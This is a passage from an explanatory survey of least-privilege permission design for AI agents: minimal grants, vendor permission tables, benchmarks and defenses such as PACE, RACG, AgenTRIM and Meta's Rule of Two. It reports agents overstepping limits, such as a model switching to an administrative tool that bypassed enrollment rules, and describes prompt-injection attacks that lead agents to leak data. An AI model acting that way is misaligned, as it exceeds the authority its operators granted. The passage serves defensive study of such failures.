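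Another approach is to train the agent to use less of its authority. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, rewarded a small model for completing tasks and penalized it for exceeding the authority each task required. On 500 new tasks, the share of runs in which it exceeded that authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share in which it completed the task safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, the models from the other two training runs reached about 86% safe completion, compared with 97.63% for the best one.

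Tu and Tu recommend using this training alongside permission checks and sandboxes, not instead of them. A trained agent may avoid using a permission it holds, but an attacker who takes control of the agent can still use it.

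## Is there a single least-privileged answer?

A task can have more than one minimal sufficient grant. For example, the support agent can deliver the report with either *f* and *e* or *f* and *p*. An operator who wants to grant the least privilege still has to choose between these two grants.

### Partial orders and antichains

A total order ranks every pair of items, as size ranks numbers, while a partial order can leave some pairs unranked. Containment is a partial order on sets. The set {*f*} is below {*f*, *e*}, but {*f*, *e*} and {*f*, *p*} are incomparable because neither contains the other. An antichain is a group of items in which every pair is incomparable.

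"Minimal" and "minimum" therefore mean different things. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant is below it, and it is the minimum if it is below all the others. No minimal grant is below another, so the minimal grants form an antichain. With finitely many permissions, a minimum exists exactly when there is only one minimal grant.

The operator can also look at the permissions that all the sufficient grants share. If these are enough for the task, they are the minimum; otherwise, there is no single minimum. The two grants for the report share only *f*, which can't deliver anything, so the report has no single minimum. The support agent's three minimal correction sets, {*f*}, {*e*, *p*} and {*t*, *w*}, also form an antichain, meaning that none of them contains another.

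Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, attribute the lack of a single least-privileged answer to alternative plans. One plan may need a secret stored on the user's computer while another needs a remote service, and neither requirement includes the other. The operator could resolve this by choosing one plan. But Xu shows in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* that a task can lack a single least-privileged answer even when its exact operations are fixed, because of how the vendor has divided those operations into permissions.

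Suppose a calendar service offers three permissions. "View" allows listing events. "Manage" allows listing, creating and deleting them. "Create" allows creating events and inviting outsiders to them. An agent that has to list and create events can hold either "Manage", which also lets it delete events, or both "View" and "Create", which also let it invite outsiders.

### Comparing grants by what they authorize

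Xu looked for such cases in two published tables. One lists which of 919 permissions authorize each endpoint (an operation a program can request) in Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach mail, files and accounts in Microsoft 365. The other covers 23,852 methods in 517 Google services. Of these methods, 46% have more than one permission that authorizes them, and one has 73.

Let *M*(*s*) be the set of operations that permission *s* authorizes. The footprint of a grant *F*, written *A*(*F*), is the union of *M*(*s*) over all the permissions in *F*. A task *T* is a set of operations, and *F* is sufficient for *T* if *T* ⊆ *A*(*F*). One grant is below another if its footprint is a proper subset of the other's.

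Comparing permissions by their footprints avoids the false ties that come from comparing only their names. For example, Google's advertising service has the permissions "adsense" and "adsense.readonly". The footprint of "adsense" contains that of "adsense.readonly", so "adsense.readonly" ranks as less privileged.

Finding the minimal grants is another hitting-set problem. Each operation in the task has a list of permissions, any one of which would authorize it, and a sufficient grant must contain at least one permission from every list. In the calendar example, the lists are {View, Manage} for listing events and {Manage, Create} for creating them. The minimal hitting sets are {Manage} and {View, Create}. Xu's program enumerates these sets exactly, then compares their footprints.

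Comparing footprints is necessary because a grant can be too broad even when no permission can be removed from it. For example, an agent that holds only "adsense" and needs to read reports can't give up that permission, but it could swap it for "adsense.readonly". An operator who only tests removing each permission would miss this.

### How often the minimum is missing

Xu built the tasks from the tables. A Graph task is a group of 2 to 12 endpoints whose web addresses begin with the same two parts. A Google resource task is all the methods for one type of object, such as a calendar event.

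| Table and type of access | Tasks | Share with no unique minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, on behalf of a work user | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, app acting on its own | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, on behalf of a personal user | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, by resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |

The figure for personal accounts is based on only eight tasks without a minimum. Random combinations of two, three or five methods from the same Google service gave rates of 3.4% to 4.0%, so the low Google figure doesn't depend on grouping methods by resource. The companies' figures probably differ because Google divides access within each service more finely.

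Microsoft advises developers to request the least privileged permissions their app needs. For about three in ten of the Graph tasks, that advice doesn't identify a single grant. Microsoft also marks a recommended permission for each endpoint, but Xu set those recommendations aside to study the order the table itself produces.

These rates describe the tables, and nobody knows how often a deployed agent gets such a task. The rate could be much higher or lower if agents mostly do a few common jobs. It also depends on what a vendor publishes. Xu found no such task among 1,500 built from descriptions of 1,263 other interfaces, but most of those descriptions cover how a program logs in and include little about what it may then do.

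### When the choice matters

Minimal grants for the same task can authorize very different numbers of operations. For half of the antichains in the Graph table for work users, the widest grant authorizes at least 3.6 times as many operations as the narrowest. For 27.5% of them, it authorizes more than ten times as many. An agent can edit messages in a Microsoft Teams channel with a grant that authorizes 6 operations or one that authorizes 265.

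Microsoft rates the risk of almost every permission on a scale from 1 to 4, but the ratings often don't help an operator choose between permissions. An app that lists and creates permission grants for other apps can hold "Directory.ReadWrite.All", which reaches 355 endpoints, or "DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All", which reaches 11. Both are rated 4, so the operator can't use the rating to pick the narrower one. The rating may still be right, because each permission lets the app grant further access, which is dangerous whatever else the app can reach.

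For the two main types of Graph access, the ratings tied on 67.4% and 74.4% of incomparable pairs. They also tied on about 61% of pairs in which one grant clearly contained the other, so the scale is coarse in general, and incomparability explains only some of the ties.

The pair with 355 and 11 endpoints also shows how little it takes to make two grants incomparable. The narrower permission must reach at least one endpoint that the broader one doesn't, but the other ten could all be shared. Most operators would call the narrower permission less privileged. Among 98 antichains that Xu examined more closely, 63.3% contained a grant that was the smallest, or tied for smallest, on four measures of risk at once:

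- the number of operations it authorizes
- the number of those that change something
- the number of services it reaches
- whether it reaches any administrative functions

In such cases, an operator who accepts these measures has an easy choice.

### BigQuery: a choice that depends on the risk

The measures can also disagree. Xu found that at least two of them ranked the two grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of the incomparable pairs in Google's table, and for 23.4% and 15.7% of those in the two main Graph tables. One such pair concerns an agent that has to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analyzing large datasets.

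| | "bigquery" | "cloud-platform.read-only" |
|---|---|---|
| Methods authorized | 286 | 565 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

The "bigquery" permission reaches about half as many methods and fewer services, but more than twice as many of its methods change something. Surprisingly, a permission called "read-only" has 61 methods that appear to change something. Xu inferred this mainly from the type of web request, so some may be harmless queries that the filter missed.

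An operator who mainly fears that an attacker will make the agent delete data should choose the read-only permission. One who fears leaks may prefer "bigquery", because it exposes fewer services. A weighted sum still depends on the operator's view of how much worse a change is than a read. If a method that changes something counts *c* times as much as one that only reads, the totals are 142 + 144*c* for "bigquery" and 504 + 61*c* for the read-only permission. The total for "bigquery" is lower when *c* is below about 4.4. Under MiniScope's default cost, which counts methods, *c* is 1 and "bigquery" has the lower total.

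### Vendors can remove some of these choices

Both permissions in an incomparable pair cover the task, so a vendor could always add a third that authorizes only what the two have in common. In the calendar example, the new permission would allow only listing and creating events. Xu thinks such additions are most realistic where the choice is between a coarse permission for a small area and a fine one for a large area. This category covers 41.3% to 66.9% of the incomparable pairs, but it also includes the pairs that fit no other category.

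Microsoft is already dividing its permissions more finely. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) describes three new permissions. One of them, "User.Create", lets an app create accounts without letting it change or delete existing ones, but administrators have to notice new permissions like this to benefit from them.

A finer permission can also create a new choice. Another of the three, "AppRegistration.Create", lets an app register new apps without the much broader "Application.ReadWrite.All". An agent that manages app registrations also needs to read information, so Xu's program pairs the new permission with "Directory.Read.All". Together they reach 297 endpoints, 20 of which change something. "Application.ReadWrite.All" reaches 243, 153 of which change something. The new pair is much safer against unwanted changes but reaches more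 endpoints overall.

### Why a benchmark may need one right answer

Benchmarks usually avoid incomparable grants by design. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents choose a skill, and then tools, with no more privilege than a request needs. Every skill and tool has a privilege level from 0 (observing) to 4 (bulk or administrative control), which the model doesn't see. The correct skill for a request is the lowest-level one that can fulfill it. The correct set of tools is the one with the lowest maximum level, and ties go to the set with fewer tools.

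The researchers built the benchmark so that these answers are unique. Each request comes from a template with one lowest sufficient level, and only one skill of the relevant kind has that level. They also made sure that broader skills could do the same work. For example, a skill that can only observe the mailbox can check the number of unread emails, and so can one that can manage the whole mailbox.

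This is a reasonable design for testing restraint. A model that picks the management skill has clearly taken more than it needed, and the benchmark can score that. If the options were incomparable, the score would partly reflect the benchmark designers' view of risk. Two reviewers checked 200 of the answers and agreed on 193. Most of the other seven involved choosing between one coarse tool and several fine ones, a choice that is common in the vendors' tables.

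The problem arises when the same kind of scale is applied to real permissions. Xu reconstructed the FORTIS levels from the names and request types of Google's methods. Depending on the version, the levels tied on 90.7% to 98.7% of incomparable pairs. The reconstruction omits the tie-break by number of tools, so it tests the scale rather than the whole benchmark.

### Which minimal grant do models choose?

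Xu also asked six frontier models to choose between grants. In the main test, for each of 285 Graph tasks, each model saw the minimal grants mixed with larger ones, in random order and without labels, and was told to pick the grant with the least additional authority. Of 1,708 choices, 99.0% were minimal. But for 22.1% of the choices, another option was at least as good on all four measures of risk and better on at least one.

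A grant can be minimal and still score worse than an alternative on every measure, because minimality depends on which operations a grant authorizes, while the measures count how many. The permission with 355 endpoints is minimal even though the alternative has 11. No positive weighting of the four measures would favor the choices in that 22.1%, so caring more about some of those risks than others can't explain them. Those choices could make sense only because of something the measures omit, such as how sensitive the data is.

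The 99.0% seems to conflict with FORTIS, where ten models chose an unnecessarily privileged skill, or none, for 35.5% to 52.7% of requests. The instructions probably explain much of the difference, since Xu asked for the least authority and the FORTIS prompt deliberately didn't mention it. Xu's models also chose from a finished list, while a deployed agent has to write its own request and may ask for too little or name a permission that doesn't exist. Some of the larger options on Xu's list only added one permission to a minimal grant, which may make them easier to reject than realistic excessive grants.

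More information helped the models choose less privilege. In a separate test that offered only minimal grants, they chose the one with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when they saw only the names, and 79.9% when they also saw the number of operations. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues found that labeling tools with their privilege reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026). However, the models' choices were not stable. When Xu asked the same question five times with some randomness in the output, a model gave the same answer every time in 73.7% of cases.

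### What a repair tool should show

When a program returns only one grant or repair, its cost function or search order has already determined the choice between risks. Xu therefore recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant. MiniScope already asks the user for approval, so its prompt could include the alternatives.

A repair tool can rule out some alternatives without human judgment because they open an unsafe path. If either a stored web page or an internal file can answer a staff question, {*w*} and {*f*} are both minimal grants. But if the same agent also replies to tickets by email, adding *f* creates the unsafe path *tfe*, while adding *w* is safe. The tool should check for this before it prompts anyone for a preference.

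It can also drop alternatives that are worse on every measure the operator cares about. For the support agent's three minimal correction sets, suppose the operator cares about the number of changes and the number of tasks lost:

| Permissions removed | Changes | Tasks lost per 100 | Worse than another option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 1 | 35 | no |
| *e*, *p* | 2 | 25 | no |
| *t*, *w* | 2 | 65 | yes, than *e*, *p* |

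The two that remain are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option is at least as good on both measures and better on one. In larger problems, most minimal correction sets are not Pareto-optimal, and earlier methods had to list all of them to find the ones that are. Guerreiro, Cortes and colleagues (2022), in *Exact and approximate determination of the Pareto set using minimal correction subsets*, give a search method that lists only Pareto-optimal sets.

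This filter relies on the operator having named all the relevant measures. Baste, Jaffke and colleagues (2019) argue in *FPT Algorithms for Diverse Collections of Hitting Sets* that people often can't do this in advance, and may only recognize what matters when they see concrete alternatives. The researchers recommend showing a few good solutions that differ from each other as much as possible. For example, an operator might see that removing *f* still lets an attacker publish pages on the company's website, and decide that this matters more than the number of changes.

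They measure difference by counting the items that are in one solution but not the other, so {*f*} and {*e*, *p*} differ by 3. If each unsafe set has at most *d* permissions, finding *r* different repairs, each with at most *k* changes, takes time proportional to *r*² × *d*^(*kr*), times a polynomial in the number of permissions. With *d* = 3 and *r* = 3, the factor *d*^(*kr*) is 729 for repairs of two changes but about 14 million for repairs of five. The guarantee is therefore most useful when repairs are small and the approver wants to see only a few.

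PRISM also produces several near-optimal solutions, which need not be minimal. For the assistant that reports failed software releases, it offered four further candidates, one of which let the assistant comment on existing reports instead of creating new ones. The administrator chose the version that best fitted the team's conventions, which PRISM could not take into account. When Luo and colleagues replaced the sampling method with a greedy search, success rates and blast radius changed little. But the average difference between the candidates, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.68 to 0.19, so the administrator would have had to choose among very similar options.

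Some evidence suggests that people want more than a yes-or-no prompt. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people a system that offers permissions of different scope, such as searching only the current file or its whole folder. Fifteen preferred it to ordinary prompts, and participants granted lasting permissions of limited scope 3.5 times as often as they granted lasting, unlimited ones in the ordinary system. In that example, the file is inside the folder, so the file-only permission is clearly narrower. Choosing between "bigquery" and "cloud-platform.read-only" is harder, because the approver has to decide whether unwanted changes or wider access would do more harm.

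## Which changes are milder than taking a permission away?

The best repair so far prevents the support agent from completing 25 of every 100 tasks, but the solver that found it could only remove whole permissions. An operator can also restrict how the agent uses a permission. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it may take there.

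Suppose the operator limits email to a list of addresses and publishing to pages that only staff can read. If 12 of the 15 ticket replies, 3 of the 5 reports and 3 of the 5 client mailings still go through, the agent loses 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 tasks per 100 instead of 25.

The solver can find this repair with the same methods. The operator splits *e* into *e*₁ (email to listed addresses) and *e*₂ (email to anyone else), and splits *p* into *p*₁ (publish to staff) and *p*₂ (publish to outsiders). If only *e*₂ and *p*₂ give an attacker an outlet, the minimal unsafe sets become *tfe*₂, *tfp*₂, *wfe*₂ and *wfp*₂, and removing *e*₂ and *p*₂ breaks all four. Adding possible changes never makes the best answer worse, because the solver can still choose any of the old ones.

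The table orders the main options by how much authority they take away, starting with the mildest.

| Change | Tasks lost per 100 | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to prefer less powerful tools | 0 | the language model's obedience |
| Limit email to listed addresses and publishing to staff | 7 | trustworthy recipients |
| Require approval for every email and publication | 0, but a person makes 25 decisions | careful approval |
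| Grant permissions for one task at a time | 0 | tasks that share no memory or files |
| Remove email and publishing | 25 | no further condition |

A change that withholds more authority doesn't always limit the agent's work more. Granting permissions one task at a time withholds more authority than an address list does, but only while the agent doesn't need that authority.

### Telling the agent to prefer less powerful tools

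Adding an instruction is a very small change, but it closes no unsafe path, because the agent still holds every permission and an attacker's text may override the instruction. The instruction could still lead the agent to use less authority in ordinary work.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much authority agents use when they have a choice. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that can complete it. Three are ordinary, and three have more power than the task needs, such as an administrator's override. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, and a second call succeeds. The agent fails if, within five turns, it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

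Six of the 11 models failed more than 30% of the tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, failed 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each failed fewer than 10%. The temporary errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, but in 13 tasks it did so after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two. One small model was asked to enroll a student in a course. When the ordinary tool was briefly unavailable, it switched to an administrative tool that bypassed the enrollment rules.

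Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It reduced one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's failure rate on ToolPrivBench rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. An instruction to use the least privilege helped, but less once tools had started to fail.

Training aimed at this problem worked better. Yang and colleagues first showed models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalized them for turning to powerful ones too early. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests barely changed. The training tasks were new but had the same pattern of one error followed by success, so the model may partly have learned to retry once.

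Parkinson and colleagues tested their privilege labels by running the same 544 tasks on eight models. Each label gave a tool's class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They also used a stricter measure, which counted how often an agent finished without using a powerful tool. The table shows Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most on this stricter measure.

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
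|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. In one task, the model had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried each of the three ordinary tools once before using the same powerful one. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked.

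The combination wasn't best for every model. GPT-5.2 finished without a powerful tool in 68.9% of tasks with the instruction alone and in 65.8% with both. For five of the eight models, this share was below a third even in the best condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored low partly because it often stopped and reported the errors, which is safe but leaves the task undone.

Labels that gave each tool's response time instead of its privilege didn't help, so the content of the labels matters. In a smaller test on two models, most of the benefit remained when 30% of the label values were random. This also means a model may follow a wrong label, so the labels must come from a source that an attacker can't edit.

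Even with both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks, although neither study included an attacker. Newer models may choose better. An operator can use these measures to reduce accidents, but shouldn't count them as part of a correction set.

### Limiting arguments and recipients

An address list closes a path only if a program outside the language model checks every email against it and the people on the list are trustworthy. Anyone can file a ticket with the support agent, so a list that automatically included everyone who filed one would include the attacker. Even a genuine client could file a ticket that makes the agent send another client's files. If the operator can't rule this out, *e*₁ is an outlet too, and the repair that loses 7 tasks doesn't close every path. A stricter rule would let each client receive only files about that client.

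The operator sets such limits in advance. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to find a mild change at the moment of each call, by editing the dangerous part and letting the rest go ahead. The system records where each argument of a proposed call came from in a graph, with edges from each argument to the operation and from the operation to its effect. If the effect is unsafe, the system has to disconnect it from any private data or untrusted text that the arguments came from.

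Earlier calls have already happened, so PACE can cut only the edges of the current one. It can block the whole call, or it can edit every argument that leads back to private data or untrusted text. The minimum cut is the cheaper of the two:

cost of the cut = min(cost of blocking the call, total cost of editing those arguments)

Suppose the support agent proposes an email whose address came from a ticket and whose text came from an internal file. Editing only the text would leave the email connected to the ticket through the address, so PACE would have to edit both. If each edit has a penalty of 2 and blocking the email has a penalty of 5, the two edits have the lower total penalty, 4.

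In practice, PACE can rarely use an edit. The new value must reveal nothing about the original, including its length, and the original must not affect whether the agent makes the call. The second condition is hard to establish, because the model might never have proposed the email if the file had said something else. PACE therefore treats edits as unavailable by default, which leaves only blocking. In one set of tests, Li and colleagues counted 5,911 decisions to block and 365 records that contained an edit, and they caution that such a record doesn't prove the edit took effect.

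Blocking calls this often makes an agent much less useful. On 198 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks and prompt injections, an undefended agent completed 76.8% of its tasks, while an agent with only the graph check completed 13.6%. The full system completed 67.2%, largely because a second check can restore a blocked call if the user's own request authorizes its effects. In these cases, 37.4% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and none succeeded against the full system.

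Restoring a call reopens the connection that the cut closed, so the proof that private data can't reach the unsafe effect no longer applies. Li and colleagues also define a stricter version that always keeps the cut, but all their experiments used the version that can restore calls.

Their finding about edits doesn't count against address lists, because a list either lets an email through unchanged or refuses it. PACE's second check similarly limits a call to the resources and arguments that the user's request covers. The evidence therefore favors limits set before the agent reads any untrusted text.

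### Requiring approval: the Agents Rule of Two

Requiring approval lets the agent keep a permission but use it only with a person's consent. Each decision takes someone's attention, so it matters which calls need approval. The person makes 25 decisions per 100 of the support agent's tasks if every email and publication needs approval, but only 7 if approval is required just for those outside the address and staff limits. In the second case, the agent loses no tasks as long as the person approves all the legitimate requests.

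Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of these properties within a session, which lasts until the agent starts again with an empty context. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent must be supervised by a person or through another reliable check.

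The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but C also covers changes to a system. An agent that reads strangers' messages and controls a company's servers has all three properties, even if it can't send any data out. Whether an agent has all three depends on what the operator calls sensitive. If the company's website counts as a sensitive system, the support agent has all three with only *t* and *p*, because a ticket could make it publish a false notice.

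An agent can lose a property without losing a whole permission. Meta describes an email assistant that could satisfy the rule by reading messages only from trusted senders, by working without access to real private data, or by sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. A travel assistant could ask its user to confirm each booking and could open only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it builds itself, because it could hide private data in them.

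The agent can change which two properties it has during a session, if the order is right. The support agent could research a question on web pages and email the results, then permanently lose both outlets before it opens an internal file. The reverse order would be unsafe, because if the agent read a web page and a file and then regained email, it could carry out an instruction from the page.

The rule is quick to apply because it replaces a search for unsafe paths with three questions. But it doesn't find the smallest set of permissions, since an agent with only two of the properties may still have many permissions it doesn't need. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and notes that a design that satisfies it can still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

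### Showing a tool only when the task has reached it

An operator can also hide a risky tool until the agent needs it and is authorized to use it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call their version of this Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG). In RACG, each tool's description states what the tool requires, what it produces, how risky it is and which facts must be true before the agent may use it. For example, an email tool might require that someone has confirmed the recipient.

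Before each step, RACG looks for the best sequence of tools that leads to the goal. It gives each sequence a score and picks the lowest:

score = number of calls + *λ* × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The operator sets *λ*, the maximum number of extra calls worth making to avoid each point of risk. With *λ* = 2, avoiding one high-risk tool is worth up to eight extra calls. RACG then shows the agent only the tools for the next step, and hides a risky one if its required facts are missing. If a trusted tool can establish a missing fact, RACG shows that tool instead. If none can, RACG shows no risky tool and requests outside help.

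Iyer and Babu tested RACG with a simulated agent that obeyed every injected instruction if it could see the necessary tool. The agent completed all 182 ordinary test tasks with either filter in the table and with no filter. The last column comes from 240 separate attacks.

| Tools the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% |
| Those needed for the next step | 0.20 | 25% |
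| Those that RACG allowed, with *λ* = 2 | 0.18 | 0% |

Most of the reduction in visible tools came from showing only those needed for the next step. The authorization check then stopped the remaining attacks. A low *λ* didn't let any attacks through, but at *λ* = 0.5 the agent completed only 89% of its tasks because RACG kept choosing short routes through risky tools that it then had to hide.

Seven real language models had the same attack results, 25% without the authorization check and 0% with it. This is weak evidence about the models' judgment, because the simpler filter had shown the dangerous tool too early in exactly a quarter of the test tasks, and the researchers made the models choose a tool wherever the service allowed it.

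RACG's protection depends on where the required facts come from. If an email's own text can count as confirmation of its recipient, an attacker can write that text and defeat the protection. RACG also doesn't check how the agent uses a tool once it becomes visible. When the support agent legitimately replies to a ticket, it can see the email tool, so an injected instruction could still change the address or the text. Combining RACG with an address list would limit that damage.

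### Granting permissions for one task or a limited time

Granting permissions separately for each task lets the support agent keep doing all its work, as long as the tasks share no memory or files. Someone other than the agent must also start each task, or instructions in a ticket could lead the agent to start a new task with different permissions.

A time limit alone is weaker. Suppose the agent has permission to read internal files for ten minutes, and an hour later it receives permission to send email. It never holds *f* and *e* at the same time, but the files it read may still be in its context by then.

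In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (October 2026), Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, three of the researchers who tested the privilege labels, proposed a way to address this problem. An agent would normally hold a small set of permissions and borrow others for short periods. The owner would decide in advance what the agent may borrow, and a separate program would issue the permissions and withdraw them when the time is up. The program would also enforce a ceiling, a list of combinations that the agent may never have, including all three properties in Meta's rule.

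The program tracks these properties for the whole session. Once the agent borrows access to private data, the session counts as having private data even after the access expires. If the session also involves untrusted text, the program refuses any outlet until the agent's context is erased.

Borrowing also uses up a budget, which refills over time. The cost per minute is:

cost = *s* × (sum of *h* × *w* over all borrowed permissions)

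Here *w* is a permission's power, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent makes many requests in a short time. The factor *s* depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. It is 1.5 if the session has one of Meta's three properties and 3 if it has two. The program never allows the third.

The paper's example is a coding agent that has to fix a public project. Reading the code exposes the agent to untrusted text, so the rate for read access is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Write access adds an outlet, so the rate for both is 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute. Borrowing both for 20 minutes would use 240 units. If the agent instead reads the code for 14 minutes to find the fault, then borrows write access for only the last six, it uses 93. The agent can see these rates and can return a permission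 early.

In a second example, an injected instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private projects before its budget runs out, but the program refuses its request to publish. The program refuses again 15 minutes after the access has ended, because the session still counts as having private data. The ceiling prevents the leak, while the budget only limits how much private code the agent can hold and for how long. Those limits would not be enough on their own, because a leak can take seconds.

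Both examples come from a short simulation with numbers that Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration. The researchers haven't tested whether an agent would respond to the prices, whether owners could handle the requests for exceptions, or whether the program could keep track of everything the agent can do. The guarantees fail if a tool holds a login the program doesn't know about, or if someone mislabels a tool's properties. The label study suggests that visible costs alone would often delay the use of powerful tools rather than prevent it, but the study didn't combine those costs with an enforced budget.

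The ceiling would also block legitimate tasks that need all three properties, such as the billing task, which requires *t*, *f* and *e*. Granting permissions one task at a time can't help, because this task alone needs the whole unsafe set. The operator could instead narrow two of the task's permissions, so that the agent can open only the account named in the ticket and email only the address already stored in that account. An attacker who named another customer's account would then make the agent send that customer an unwanted email, but would receive nothing.

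## How much useful work survives the restrictions?

The support agent loses 25 tasks per 100 after the best removal and 7 after milder limits, but these figures come from an invented task list. Several teams have measured what happens to real agents when a program restricts their tools. None of the systems in these tests computes a smallest correction set, so the results only indicate how much useful work an agent might lose to such a repair.

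### What a fair test measures

A fair test runs the same model on the same tasks with and without the restrictions. An agent that completes 70 of 100 tasks under restrictions may have completed 70 or 90 without them, so the restricted score alone doesn't show how much useful work the restrictions prevented.

Measuring how much useful work a guard blocks under attack requires attacking the unguarded agent too. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) tested two language models, Qwen and Hermes, on delivering a report with no guard, with a hand-written guard and with the paper's own system. Without an attack, both models completed all five deliveries in every condition. Under attack, Qwen completed 5 of 20 and Hermes 10 of 20, whether or not they were guarded. Both guards stopped all unauthorized sends, which the unguarded Qwen had made in 15 of 20 runs. The missing deliveries were due to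 the attack, but someone who tested only the guarded agents would have blamed the guards.

Success rates don't show why a task failed, so a fair test also counts the legitimate calls that the restrictions refused. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversational attacks on agents, does this for a defense called Policy-Guard, which blocked 374 calls in 1,242 conversations without an attack. It correctly blocked 52 calls that the task didn't authorize. It held 175 legitimate calls only until the agent had completed a step such as asking for confirmation. The other 147 were also legitimate, but Policy-Guard never approved them. They occurred in 101 conversations, 100 of which failed. Some of those would have failed without Policy-Guard too, because total failures rose by only 83, from 91 to 174.

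Such a count still covers only the calls that the agent happened to make. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, ask a defense about other calls too. In one of their tasks, the agent has to read a landlord's notice and raise a rent payment to 1,200. At each step, they also ask whether the defense would let the agent redirect a different payment to an attacker or check the account balance, neither of which the task needs. The answers give two scores:

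leakage = total weight of the unneeded calls allowed / total weight of the unneeded calls offered

sufficiency = number of needed calls allowed / number of needed calls offered

The weight of an unneeded call ranges from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible payment. A defense that refuses everything has no leakage, but its sufficiency is 0. Similarly tight restrictions can allow very different amounts of useful work. Sharma and colleagues tested five defenses, two of which had almost the same leakage, but agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks with one than with the other.

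Most of the evidence below comes from two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, with injections hidden in the data the agent reads. In τ²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, the agent serves a simulated customer while following a company's written rules.

### Progent: rules for each call

Progent, a 2025 system, often serves as a baseline. It uses a language model to turn the user's request into rules that allow or deny individual tool calls based on their arguments, and the model can revise those rules as results come in.

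In *Authorization Closure Graph*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Progent on τ²-bench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini-3.6-Flash. On the 50 airline tasks, the three models completed an average of 64.0% with Progent and 64.7% without restrictions. On the 114 retail tasks, the average fell from 78.6% without restrictions to 57.0% with Progent, and each model lost at least 17 percentage points.

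This loss was avoidable on the retail tasks. AgentSpec, another system in the same test, checks calls against fixed rules, and each model's success with it stayed within one point of its unrestricted result. AgentSpec was also as safe as Progent by one measure. Across the three models, each system had 12 retail runs that contained an unsafe change, compared with 26 without restrictions.

These Progent results come from another team's paper, which proposes a competing system. τ²-bench may also not show Progent at its best, because it tests obedience to company rules rather than resistance to injected instructions.

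### AgenTRIM: different tools at every step

Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, change what the agent may use as it works. Their system labels tools that only read as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk. What happens next depends on the calls that the agent proposes:

- If all of them are low-risk, the agent keeps every low-risk tool.
- If all of them are high-risk, it gets only the tools it proposed.
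- If they are mixed, it gets the low-risk tools and has to propose the others again later.

A language model then approves or rejects each high-risk call. Its input includes a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning. The support agent could therefore always read tickets and files, but it would need that model's approval for each email.

On AgentDojo, agents with AgenTRIM completed more tasks than unrestricted ones, both with and without an attack. Attacks also succeeded less often than with any of the benchmark's own four defenses. AgenTRIM also splits the task into short steps and tracks what remains, which probably explains the improvement without an attack better than removing tools does. Task completion fell significantly when the researchers removed the progress summary. The extra steps made the agent take about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much.

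The protection is less certain than a fixed rule's, because injected text in the tools' output could enter the summary and influence the judge. Betser and colleagues took the results for Progent and three other defenses from those systems' own papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of AgenTRIM's lead over them.

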